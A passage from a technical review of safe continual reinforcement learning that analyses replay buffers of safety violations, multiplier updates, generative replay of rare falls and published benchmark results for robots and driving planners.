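For a stored fall, the advantage A is strongly negative, and q is the ratio of the current policy's probability of the action to the old policy's. With an ε of 0.2, a common setting, PPO's clipped objective is flat for any q below 0.8, so the record has no effect on the policy in that range. If the old policy rolled forward with a probability of 0.6, the current policy's probability could drift from 0.001 to 0.48 before the record affected it. The stored advantage also depends on how the old policy behaved after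 each step and on an old value of λ. A PPO agent that needs to keep its violations can use them to train a separate off-policy cost critic, or turn them into supervised examples with a safe target.

### Replacing the recorded action

A designer can turn a violation into a safe lesson for the policy in several ways. One is a negative label, which trains the policy to make the recorded action less likely, for instance with the loss −log(1 − π(a|s)). The designer doesn't have to supply an alternative action, but the policy isn't shown what to do instead, and lowering the probability of rolling forward may raise that of reversing into a wall. A negative label also suits only the steps where the action was at fault, which excludes the last second before the fall, when no action can prevent it.

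The designer can also wait until the robot is good at task 1, then run the trained policy on the stored states and overwrite the old probabilities and values with its outputs. This takes one pass through the 1,000 records and makes cloning useful again. Language models can also be trained on stored outputs in this way. But a trained robot rarely visits the edge, so its outputs there may be poor, and the designer should check them in simulation or against the cost critic.

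Training on a corrected action is more direct. Liu and colleagues use the cost critic to find one. When the critic predicts that the policy's action will exceed the limit, they try small random changes, select one that lowers the predicted excess without straying far from the original action, and train the policy towards the result. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced violations with similar or higher reward. However, the correction depends on the critic's accuracy, and if the critic has forgotten the stairs, the method would make no change. Two driving methods from 2026 check corrections in a simulator instead.

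### Corrections from failed drives

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, start with a policy that scores 4,096 fixed candidate paths, each four seconds long, and takes the best. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The policy drives through recorded traffic scenarios in simulation, and the system logs collisions, departures from the road, near misses and disagreements with the human driver.
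2. For each failure, it collects the states from the preceding 40 steps, or four seconds.
3. It restores the scene at each state and scores up to 1,024 candidate paths for safety, progress, comfort and other criteria. If none is acceptable, it discards the state as unrecoverable.
4. It stores up to 256 of the best paths, with their scores, as the training target. The human's actual path counts heavily if the car is still close to it, and not at all if the car is far away.
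5. The policy trains on the new corrections, up to 4,096 samples from earlier rounds, and some ordinary human driving. A further loss keeps its outputs on the old samples close to stored ones.

The policy never copies its own failed action, and step 3 removes the states where no good action exists. A violation buffer for a cost critic should keep those states, because the critic has to learn that they lead to a fall.

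On 272 difficult scenarios, the benchmark score rose from 60.7 to 83.5 in five rounds. Training on the human drives from the same scenarios reached only 60.8. Training on the corrections without replay peaked at 79.5 in round four and dropped to 76.2 in round five, which suggests that replay helped the agent retain earlier corrections. The agent became overly cautious in the first round, when its collision score rose from 75.6 to 91.4 but its route progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. By round five, progress had recovered to 91.8.

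The main weakness is that the policy was scored on the same scenarios it trained on. Its score also improved from 65.3 to 78.4 in a test where the other vehicles reacted to it, but that test reused those scenarios. The rounds repeat one task, so they show that the policy retains corrections within a task but don't test whether it retains them across different tasks.

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that outputs a path directly. When a path leads to a collision or leaves the road, the simulator identifies when it went wrong and which object or road edge was involved. The system then searches a bank of human paths, starting with those most like the failed one, for a close match that is safe in the current scene. The model receives the scene and the failed path, and learns to output the diagnosis and then the corrected path.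 At test time it receives only the scene, and the test scenes are separate from those used in training.

Training on 32,650 such records raised the overall score from 87.7 to 88.6, and a further stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 91.7. Using the human driver's path as the target, with the same failures and diagnoses, gave 88.2, even though the human paths scored slightly higher on average than the retrieved ones. Corrections may be easier to learn when they are close to what the model already does, but the difference between 88.6 and 88.2 is small. Reinforcement learning without the correction stage reached 91.2. It scored higher than the full method on progress (88.8 against 87.2) but lower on collision avoidance (97.8 against 98.7). The method makes one pass over the failures and has no later tasks.

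### Updating the multiplier

Written as a formula, the standard scheme that Kushwaha and colleagues describe for adjusting λ is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where J<sub>c</sub>(π) is the expected total cost of the current policy and η a step size. Some off-policy agents estimate this cost from the replay buffer. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of safety benchmarks, describes one that learns λ, the policy and the critics together from buffer data.

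That goes badly wrong with a violation buffer. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the robot's true average cost is 0.02. A tenth of each batch comes from stored accidents, each with 20 run-up steps and the fall. In 11 of those 21 states the robot can no longer stop, so the cost critic correctly predicts a cost of about 10 whatever the policy does. The batch average is then at least

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times\tfrac{11}{21}\times10\approx0.54 ,$$

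more than five times the limit. λ would rise at every update, and no change to the policy could bring the average down. The robot would eventually stop making deliveries to avoid a cost that it isn't incurring.

The update to λ should therefore use only recent experience. Low and Kumar sample only recent states from the buffer, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use episodes from the latest policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that λ can still lag behind the policy when cost estimates are delayed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its multiplier only at intervals, because the update assumes that the policy has nearly converged.

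Violations can distort other averages in the same way. Liu and colleagues correct their cost critic by subtracting the gap between its average prediction on a batch and the average cost in recent episodes. They describe this correction as a heuristic. In the robot example the gap would be 0.52, so an action with a predicted cost of 0.6 would be corrected to 0.08 and seem to be under the limit. The correction should use only ordinary records.

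After nine buildings without stairs, the robot's multiplier λ is still near zero if it is updated only on recent data. A sensible precaution, though no direct evidence supports it, is to keep a separate multiplier for each hazard, save its value at the end of task 1, and use that value whenever training replays a stairwell state.

### When stored costs go out of date

The agent can reuse a stored cost as long as the same action in the same state would still have the same result and the same rule still applies.

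| What changed | What to do with the old records |
|---|---|
| The cost limit | Keep them and let λ adjust |
| The rule, such as a lower speed limit near people | Recompute the cost from the recorded speed and position |
| A new hazard that the old sensors did not measure | Treat its cost as unknown, not zero |
| A learned cost model, after retraining | Relabel every record |
| The building, such as a stairwell walled off | Drop the affected records |
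| The robot's brakes or load | Drop the records whose outcome would differ |
| The set of possible actions | Discard the stored action probabilities |

If the other buildings still have open stairwells, the robot's input must identify the building. Otherwise the robot can't tell the walled-off stairwell from the open ones, and the critics will average over both cases.

A change in the robot affects violations and safe passes differently. If the brakes wear out, a fall from half a metre away would still be a fall, but a safe stop from the same distance might no longer be safe, so the agent should discard the safe passes first. If the robot gets better brakes, the safe passes stay valid, but some of the falls overstate the danger.

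Low and Kumar show that relabelling can be worthwhile. After training their safety model, they ran it on old experience and added its judgements to the buffer. On two simulated walking and hopping tasks, their agent earned more reward in the first 200,000 steps than an agent without safety constraints, which they credit to the reused data. But their model needs the history before each step, and a rule about average speed over 50 steps can't be applied to a stored segment of 21 steps. A designer who expects the rules to change should therefore store longer segments, or at least a running summary of the steps before each segment.

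A corrected action can also become wrong when the building changes. In building 1, turning left at the top of the stairs was correct only while the space on the left was clear. Sun and colleagues recheck every borrowed path in the scene where the model failed. After a renovation, a robot should likewise recheck old corrections in the changed building before training on them.

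## Can violations be generated instead of stored?

A violation buffer holds real records of the robot's falls. Generative replay instead trains the robot on samples from a model that has learned to imitate past experience. The designer no longer has to choose which falls to keep, and operators who aren't allowed to keep recordings of people can still train the robot on old hazards. But violations are rare, and a model trained on data with one fall in every 1,000 transitions tends to generate falls less often than that. The shortage can grow each time the model trains on its own output.

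### Training on imitations

The basic loop adds one network, the generator, to the agent:

1. During task 1, train the generator on the robot's transitions.
2. At the start of task 2, freeze a copy of the generator.
3. Draw samples from the copy and mix them with the new transitions.
4. Train the agent on the mixture.
5. Train the generator on the same mixture, so that it can imitate both buildings, then delete the copy.
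6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every later task.

Generative replay stores no old data, and the generator stays the same size. But by task 10, the generator's only training data for the stairwell are samples produced by its earlier versions.

*Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2018) used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. The network can then generate new inputs from random codes. A simulated agent collected edible items in two rooms, where the items had different colours. The autoencoder trained on 500,000 states from the first room, then on 500,000 from the second plus an equal number of its own samples. It then rebuilt first-room states with about a quarter of the error of an autoencoder trained on the second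 room without replay. Policies that took the codes as input scored 113 in the first room with replay and 97 without, but the standard error was as high as 13. These policies were trained from scratch afterwards, so the experiment shows that replay protected the agent's perception but not whether it can protect learned behaviour.

### Diffusion models for states and actions

Later work replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data and generates a sample by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many small steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning via Diffusion-Based Dual Generative Replay*, use two of them in a method called CuGRO. It is meant for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns each task from a fixed dataset and never acts during training. One diffusion model generates states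 for a given task number. The other generates an action for a given state. A critic with a separate output for each task then scores the actions. When task K arrives, CuGRO does the following:

1. The old state generator produces states for each earlier task.
2. The old behaviour generator adds an action to each state.
3. The old critic adds its score for each pair.
4. Both generators train on the real data from task K and on the generated pairs.
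5. The critic trains on the real data, with a penalty for moving away from the old scores.

Each generator minimises

$$L=L_K+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}L_k ,$$

where L<sub>K</sub> is the error on real data from the new task, L<sub>k</sub> the error on generated data from task k, and β the mixing ratio. With β at 1, every task has equal weight, so in task 10 the current building would get a tenth of the total and the nine old buildings the rest. The right β depends on how much the new task matters compared with the old ones, according to Liu and colleagues, but their lists of training settings don't include a value for it.

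They tested the method on sequences of five simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The scores below are averages over all five tasks, measured at the end of the sequence. The swimmer has to move in a given direction. The robot-arm column gives the success rate.

| What training replays | Swimmer | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 136 | 0.24 |
| Random noise in place of states | 593 | 0.68 |
| Samples from a variational autoencoder | 175 | 0.20 |
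| Samples from a generative adversarial network | 278 | 0.30 |
| Samples from diffusion models (CuGRO) | 1,037 | 1.00 |
| Real data from all earlier tasks | 1,044 | 1.00 |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce samples that a second network misclassifies as real. On these tasks, diffusion samples were as good as real data, while the two older types of generator did worse than random noise. So a weak generator can be nearly useless even for ordinary experience.

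None of these tasks had a safety cost. CuGRO's generated pairs also contain no reward, cost or next state, so a cost critic could learn from them only by copying the old cost critic's scores, including any errors. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) points out that generating each sample takes many steps, which adds computation, and that errors build up along those steps and carry over into later training. According to *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), repeated updates can also damage the denoising process. One remedy is to train the new model to match the old one at every denoising step, instead of training it only on finished samples.

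### Dreaming with a world model

A world model predicts the next state and reward after an action, and also the cost if the designer includes it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 generative replay method by Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly that mixes generated episodes of past experience into the world model's own training. A world model can produce whole sequences, including the approach to a fall, which is an advantage over CuGRO's separate pairs.

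In a small synthetic test, Störk (2026), *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, compared replaying real experience with replaying trajectories generated by a learned world model. Forgetting, measured as the rise in error on the old task, was 4.23 without replay, 1.90 with real experience, and 2.02 with generated trajectories. Generated trajectories therefore achieved 95% of the improvement from real experience. With 20% noise in the world model's dynamics, forgetting was 2.48, and generated trajectories achieved 75% of that improvement.

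The test involved no violations. Only one transition in 1,000 was a fall, so the robot's world model could predict almost everything well and still predict that the robot would roll across the top of the stairs as if the floor continued.

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested dreaming on four small grid-world tasks learned in turn. The DreamerV3-family agents learned a world model from stored experience, trained the policy inside it, and kept all their experience in an unlimited buffer. After the last task, the world model still predicted the rewards and endings of earlier tasks accurately, but the policy had forgotten one of them in all three runs. Nijjer therefore added "dream rehearsal", in which the agent made 50 updates for each earlier task after every 2,000 steps on a new one. It started from stored states, let the current policy act in the world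 model for 15 steps, scored the imagined paths, and copied the actions from the best quarter.

All three runs then kept all four tasks, with about 15% more computation. The final score on the task that had been lost was 0.815, compared with 0.684 for copying successful real episodes from the buffer.

In one of the four tasks, the agent had to get through a gap in a wall of lethal lava. Almost every imagined path in this task ended within the 15 steps, but the first scoring rule kept adding predicted reward after the end. With that rule, the agent met the pass mark in 27%, 19% and 42% of later evaluations in the three runs. After Nijjer corrected it, the figures were 95%, 100% and 67%. Imagined episodes that contain accidents need an accurate end-of-episode mark as much as stored ones do.

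Dream rehearsal still needs storage, since every dream starts from a stored state. When Nijjer trained an agent on two tasks without a buffer, it lost most or all of its skill on the first. The agent copies only the best imagined paths, so its knowledge of the lava comes from the world model, which keeps training on real deaths in the buffer.

*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) describes a method that avoids stored states. The method trains a robot on demonstrations and generates trajectories for each old task from the opening observations of the current one. If the delivery robot used this method in building 4, each generated trajectory would begin in a building with no stairs, and the model would have to generate the stairwell.

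### How rare events fade

Even a single round of training tends to reduce a rare group's share of what a generator produces. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that diffusion models and GANs under-represent the sparse parts of their data. *CADE* (2025) raises the same concern about replay for detecting unusual events in video, where the generator may drift towards normal footage.

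In generative replay, each generator learns from the previous one, so the losses multiply. If each retraining keeps 80% of the share of falls, the share left after nine retrainings is

$$0.8^{9}\approx0.13 .$$

The first generator produces ten falls in every 10,000 samples from building 1, and the last produces 1.3. Later data cannot correct this loss because the robot never returns to building 1.

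Chance makes this worse. Suppose each retraining uses 10,000 generated transitions from building 1, and each new generator exactly reproduces the share of falls in the sample it was trained on. The expected number of falls stays at ten, but the actual number varies from one generation to the next, and once it reaches zero it stays there. By the ninth retraining, there would be about a 15% chance that the sample contains no falls. If each generator instead reproduces only 80% of the share, this rises to about 55%.

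*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports a subtler loss. The researchers trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of fresh real images and the previous generator's output. In one test on pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, the rare class, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The researchers had added noise to the generated images, which pushed common items across the boundary into the rare class and scattered the genuine examples. The robot's generator could have the same problem, producing the right number of falls but few at the edge of the stairs, and a designer who only counted falls could miss it.

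In simpler tests with two-dimensional data, each round used 128 examples, 40 of them real, and the rare group made up 5% of the real data. After six rounds, the typical core of that group had dropped below half its proper share in 26% of runs with one kind of added noise and 52% with another. Real data reduced the risk of this loss. Under the first kind of noise, the researchers predicted that the risk would stay below 20% if the rare group made up at least 3% to 4% of the data, or 6% to 7% with only 28 real examples per round. Further runs agreed with both predictions. The robot's falls are far rarer, at 0.1%, and the robot gets no new examples of them after task 1.

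### Asking for violations by label

A conditional generator takes a label as input, so the designer can request 26 falls in every batch. This sets the share of falls in the batch, but the generated falls may still be of poor quality.

*CORAL* (Rodriguez and Stromberg, 2025) found that diffusion models make less varied and lower-quality images of rare classes because their internal representations of rare and common classes overlap, so the rare images borrow features from the common ones. The problem therefore comes partly from the imbalance, as well as from the small number of examples. The robot's 1,000 falls might be enough to learn from if they weren't mixed with 999,000 other transitions. A designer can sample falls more often when training the generator, or use a separate generator for them, as *CADE* does for normal and unusual video.

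Generating rare examples by label can fail in two ways. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), a standard diffusion model given the label for pretzels or oranges, two rare classes, produced images that didn't match the label. For other rare images, it nearly copied its training data. A generator that copies the robot's falls is an inefficient way to store them and loses much of its privacy advantage.

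Wrong labels also build up. If 5% of the samples labelled as falls turn into something else at each retraining, and the next generator learns them as falls, only 63% are still falls after nine retrainings.

### What a wrong sample does to the policy

When falls vanish from the training data, the robot's cost estimate at the top of the stairs drifts. A blurred generator can do worse by teaching the robot that the stairs are safe. Suppose the true future cost of rolling over the edge is 10, but in 80% of the generated samples of that action the robot lands on level floor at zero cost. The cost critic then learns a cost of 2, and training on a larger share of these generated samples makes it learn that wrong value faster.

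If the generator invents a hazard, such as a fall in the middle of a corridor, it has the same effect as the dark carpet that the sensor mistook for a drop. The robot learns to take detours, so its own data won't correct the mistake. A person can check the 47 stored segments once, but generated segments need checking again each time the generator trains, because it makes new mistakes.

The designer can filter out some errors by recomputing the cost of each generated transition from the robot's position and a map, and discarding falls that happen far from any drop. This requires a rule that a program can evaluate, and a network that imitates records doesn't provide one.

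### Generating violations that never happened

With a written rule, a designer can generate violations without having any in the data. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, do this with a method called PROCO:

1. Train several world models on data that contains no violations.
2. Ask a language model to write a cost function from a plain description of the safety rule, and to err on the side of caution.
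3. Test the function on up to 100 real violations. It should catch them all without flagging too much safe data. If it fails, ask for a new version.
4. Start from real states and let the policy act in the world models for a few steps, with some random noise in its actions. Keep only the paths that end up breaking the rule.
5. Train a network on real and generated data to predict whether a violation has become unavoidable. For generated steps, use the most pessimistic of the world models' predictions.

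When trained on data without violations, the method that PROCO builds on was safe on none of 17 simulated tasks. Adding PROCO made it safe on 15. Average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, though part of the original method's reward came from breaking the safety rule.

The researchers trained only the safety network on generated violations. When they also trained the reward network and the policy on them, the agent stayed safe but earned much less reward. Longer imagined paths made the agent less safe in navigation tasks, where the world models were less accurate, but had little effect in tasks with a speed limit. The cautious cost function helps here because it also marks states near a violation as unsafe, so a shorter path is enough to reach an unsafe state.

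PROCO's advantage shrank as the researchers added real violations to the training data. With the full set, PROCO improved safety but lowered reward somewhat. The agents learned each task separately, so the results show that generated violations can teach a safety rule, but not that replaying them preserves the rule through later tasks.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A hand-built simulator doesn't forget, and a designer can search it for failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for collisions in which another vehicle cuts in front of a commercial self-driving truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its own position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs.

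They then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the noise, rewarding it for causing a collision with the most likely noise it can. Of 300 runs, 94.6% ended in a collision, but the noise followed much the same pattern each time. Diffusion-based failure sampling starts from random noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a diffusion model on them and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, plus ten near misses, but the noise was much more likely to occur in reality and the failures were more varied.

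The first method cost about two cents in computing per collision and the second about 52 cents. The extra cost may be worth it for a violation buffer, because a rule that merges near-duplicates would reduce most of the first method's collisions to a few segments. Neither method reproduces the real accident rate, so training has to correct for the difference, as it does for oversampled records. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable even with the truck's hardest braking, so they could train a cost critic but not a policy.

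Warner and colleagues used the failures to diagnose the truck, not to train it. A simulator is attractive for continual learning because it tests the current policy. After each new building, the operators could search a simulated copy of building 1 for falls that the robot would cause now, and add those to its training. The search can also transfer between scenes. When the researchers made the other vehicle cut in five metres closer or farther away, their trained stress-testing agent caused a collision in all 200 runs. But a simulator contains only the hazards that its builders included, so the search can't find falls in the stairwell unless the model of building 1 includes it.

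### When to generate

If the robot has real violations and may keep them, a small store is hard to beat. Its 1,000 falls fit in the buffer, are accurate, and don't degrade. Even for ordinary experience, generation has an uneven advantage over storage. In the CuGRO experiments on robot-arm tasks, CuGRO and two rival methods that stored 10,000 real states per task all reached a success rate of 1.00. When the data came from less skilled agents, CuGRO scored 0.88 and the two rivals 0.70 and 0.56, but results varied widely between runs, and the methods differed in more than their memory.

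Generation is the better choice when the operators must delete the records, or when there are few or no real violations, as in the PROCO experiments. It can also add variety to a small store. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a method that generates several different trajectories leading to a collision from a single snapshot of it. Simulated driving agents trained on 1,000 of its scenarios did better, including in ordinary traffic, than agents trained on scenarios from three earlier generation methods.

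The delivery robot could use its 47 stored segments in this way. A generator could take a fall that began on the left at low speed and produce approaches from the right or at higher speed, and a simulator or a written rule could check each one. If the generator trains only on the real segments, not on its own output, its mistakes can't build up from one building to the next.

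## Does replay keep agents safe across a sequence of tasks?

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on a sequence of tasks with a violation buffer and then counted its accidents on the earlier tasks. The closest is the 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues, which includes an agent with an ordinary replay buffer. That agent broke its safety rule much less often than an unconstrained one, but largely because it learned slowly and hardly moved.

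### A damaged robot with a speed limit

Coursey and colleagues built three simulated benchmarks. In the first, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah has to run forward as fast as it can without exceeding 3.2 metres per second. Its body changes every million steps over eight stages. It is either intact, missing its back leg or missing its front leg, and each body comes up at least twice. The second benchmark does the same to a four-legged robot, the Ant, which loses two legs at a time. In both, every step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, spending 2,000,000 steps on each task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

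The researchers trained eight on-policy algorithms with five random seeds each. Plain PPO ignores the cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update so that the expected cost stays under a limit. Safe EWC combines PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Like CLEAR, the replay agent draws half of each update from a buffer of past experience, but it omits CLEAR's cloning losses and uses PPO as its learning algorithm.

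Total cost is everything the agent incurs while training on a task, divided by the number of times it visits that task. Forgetting compares the reward at the end of one visit, r<sub>end</sub>, with the reward at the start of the next, r<sub>return</sub>, and the normalized version divides by how much the agent had improved since its initial reward, r<sub>initial</sub>:

$$\text{normalized forgetting}=\frac{r_{\text{end}}-r_{\text{return}}}{|r_{\text{end}}-r_{\text{initial}}|} .$$

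The table gives HalfCheetah results for four of the eight algorithms, averaged over the three bodies.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Normalized forgetting | Total cost (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
| CPO | 1,536.3 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| Experience replay | 504.9 | 0.173 | 666.7 ± 1,181.9 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |

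Replay had the lowest normalized forgetting of the eight algorithms and less than a tenth of PPO's cost, but it also had by far the lowest reward.

### Why the replay agent's low cost is weak evidence

Coursey and colleagues attribute the low safety cost largely to slow learning, since a robot that barely runs can't exceed the speed limit. The rewards support this. HalfCheetah episodes normally last 1,000 steps, and the reward for each step is the forward speed minus a penalty for effort of at most 0.6. On the intact body, the replay agents earned 883 per episode, so they averaged between 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second, less than half the limit. PPO earned 3,892, which requires an average speed above the limit.

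The five runs were also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Nearly all the cost came from the intact body, which averaged 1,871 per visit, compared with 104 without the front leg and 25 without the back leg. The standard deviation on the intact body was 3,454. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that large across five runs means that a single run accounted for roughly three quarters of the intact body's cost or more. Perhaps that run learned to move fast and then broke the limit while the others stayed slow.

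The normalized forgetting score also understates how much replay forgets. When the replay agent returned to a body, its reward dropped by 25% of its own final reward for the intact robot, 44% without the front leg and 93% without the back leg. The drops for Safe EWC were 15%, 15% and 51%. The normalized score divides the loss by the improvement since the start of training. Training presumably began at a negative reward, which makes the improvement larger than the final reward, so the same loss looks smaller.

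Even if the replay agent had run well, it would not have been a test of violation replay, because it trained on reward alone, with no cost term. On the intact robot, speeding raises the reward, so replaying fast running would have encouraged the agent to speed again. The buffer also gave no preference to violations.

The sequence also did not create the delivery robot's problem. The buffer held 5,000,000 transitions and no body was away for more than 2,000,000 steps, so the data from a body's last visit was still there when it came back. The speed limit applied at every stage, so an agent that ran fast enough kept meeting the hazard.

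The choice of PPO also matters because its clipped objective gives old records little influence on the policy. Coursey and colleagues recommend that future work combine replay with off-policy algorithms. They also propose, but did not try, using replay buffers to rehearse safety-critical states, which is the idea behind violation replay. They could not train the replay agent reliably on the Ant and the robot arm because it ran out of memory.

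### Cost spikes when the task changes

The robot-arm benchmark gives the clearest sign that agents can lose safe behavior even when the safety rule stays the same. The mug stood on the table in every task, yet CPO's cost jumped when it first moved from the faucet task to the button task, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic forgetting of the safety constraint.

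The first jump may instead have happened because the arm had to reach for something new and hadn't yet learned a path to the button that avoids the mug. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because CPO had already learned to push the button in nearly every episode. An average over training would not have singled out this task, because CPO's total cost per visit was much lower on the button (8,388) than on the faucet (106,108) or the drawer (91,957).

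Safe EWC avoided the spikes, but it completed the arm's tasks only 14% of the time, against 85% for CPO. The agent with the lowest cost on this benchmark, a version of PPO that adjusts λ automatically, succeeded 1% of the time. An arm can stay safe by keeping away from the mug and the button, just as a cheetah can by not running.

One weight-penalty variant, CF-EWC, is also relevant to the design of violation buffers. It gives recorded steps with higher costs less influence on the penalty, so that the network is free to change whatever produced the violations. This barely reduced the cost on HalfCheetah, which was 6,293.5, compared with 6,422.6 for the ordinary weight penalty. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting unsafe behaviour fade is not enough to prevent it, and that future methods should retain safety constraints explicitly.

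In the other experiment, they moved Safe EWC's cost penalty out of the reward and into the training loss, and the cost rose from 393.1 to 6,422.6. The penalty probably had no effect, because the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of the version with no safety term to the last digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak beside the other terms, but a recorded cost doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradients unchanged. The policy can learn from a stored violation only if its cost enters through a reward or a critic's target.

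### How stable are these rankings?

An earlier study from the same group shows how much results from five seeds can vary. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) compared CPO, PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and Safe EWC on the same two running robots, but did not test replay. On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO with EWC, which has no cost term, had a total cost of 25,044, compared with 787 for CPO and 680 for Safe EWC. CPO lost 47% of its reward between visits, and Safe EWC lost 20%.

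The 2026 study found the same broad pattern, but the order of CPO and Safe EWC reversed for the body without the front leg. In the 2025 study, Safe EWC had a cost of 17 and CPO 630. In the 2026 study, which used different settings, Safe EWC had a cost of 359 and CPO 39. The two agents nevertheless had similar final rewards within each study.

Speed confounds these results too. The researchers attribute Safe EWC's low cost without the front leg to slower running. On the Ant, both agents with a weight penalty moved too slowly to incur a high cost for the first four to five million steps. Their forgetting scores on the intact Ant were −402% and −507%, meaning that they did better when they returned to the task than when they left it. The agents were still learning to walk, so these scores reflect their general progress more than their memory.

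### Adapting a real arm

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested a similar combination on a physical robot. They first trained an arm in simulation to reach four targets under widely varied physics and sensor noise. Then they adapted the policy on the real arm to one target at a time, for 100 episodes each. Reaching a preset joint limit ended the episode and incurred a cost. After each stage, they measured reward and cost on the current target and the other three.

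The comparison covered four kinds of adaptation. Agents that trained on reward alone learned to speed up, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. An agent that also trained on cost became safer on its current target, but its combined score on the other targets fell behind. Adding elastic weight consolidation closed most of that gap, and only this version improved on the original policy over all four targets together. Part of the safety gain came from moving more slowly near a target or not approaching it fully.

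In a second task, grasping a box, the adapted policy succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real arm, up from 20%, and its average collision cost fell to zero. The adaptation used only one box position, so this test doesn't measure memory of earlier tasks.

Josifovski and colleagues stored simulated experience only to calculate which weights were important, and never trained the arm on it again. Their comparison between current and other targets is still a good model for testing replay, because it would show whether an agent stays safe only on its latest task.

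Anisimov and colleagues go further and prove that the first task stays safe. Their method lists every state in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. It then calculates a range for each network weight within which the policy always prefers a safe action, and clips every later update to keep the weights inside those ranges. On the small frozen lake, all ten runs remained completely safe on the first map and learned the second one perfectly. The average reward on the first map fell from 1.00 to 0.90.

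The guarantee depends on a complete list of risky states, which is practical on a grid but not for a robot with a camera. A violation buffer is an incomplete list of these states, so it could provide data for a similar check but would not support the proof. The researchers did not include a replay agent in their comparison, though they note that the two approaches could work together.

### Replay when driving software learns new scenes

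The best evidence on replay and collisions comes from updates to driving planners, which choose a car's path. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated each of two trained planners on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in sequence. The planners learned by imitating human drivers, so this was continual learning but not reinforcement learning. With replay, training also used 512 randomly chosen samples from each completed group.

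The researchers then ran the planners in simulation on 56 scenes from the seven groups. To pass, a car had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area, drive in the right direction, and make at least 20% of the expected progress. The progress requirement partly rules out cars that are safe only because they have stopped. The table compares each planner before the first update and after the last.

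| Planner | Scenes passed at the start | Lost / gained without replay | Lost / gained with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 48 of 56 | 28 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| PlanTF | 32 of 56 | 12 / 4 | 9 / 5 |

Replay prevented a collapse for Diffusion Planner. For PlanTF, the difference is too small to mean much, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes.

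Even the large effect depended on the order of the groups. Training on one group, labelled "stationary", did most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. When that group came last, the planner scored 0.51 higher with replay than without it, on a driving score between 0 and 1. With the order reversed, the difference was 0.01, because the damaging group came first, before there was anything to replay, and later training repaired the damage in both versions. In a third order, the group came fourth and the final difference was only 0.05, but the planner without replay had drifted much further from the human drivers' paths in between. Its average error peaked at 12.6 metres, against 4.1 with replay. A car driving during that stage would have needed replay's protection, even though the final scores were close.

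Li and colleagues also tested the final planners on 630 scenes. The Diffusion Planner updated with replay scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 before any updates. Replay limited the harm from updating, but keeping the old planner would still have been better. The replayed samples were ordinary driving, not chosen to favor near misses or collisions, and pass rates don't separate collisions from other failures.

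In other driving studies, too, agents can appear safe because they are overly cautious. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that reached a collision-avoidance score of 0.99 when reinforcement learning adjusted all its weights. The planner also became too conservative, with progress scores of about 0.81 and 0.82, and forgot cases it had handled before.

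The parking experiments by Nolle and colleagues did not measure safety, but they show that alternatives to replay can be weak at preventing forgetting. After all four tasks, PPO's success rate on the earlier ones had dropped by an average of 0.90. Elastic weight consolidation, at its best setting, reduced the drop only to 0.76. A third agent, which trains its policy inside a learned world model, forgot perpendicular parking as quickly as PPO did.

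### What an average cost hides

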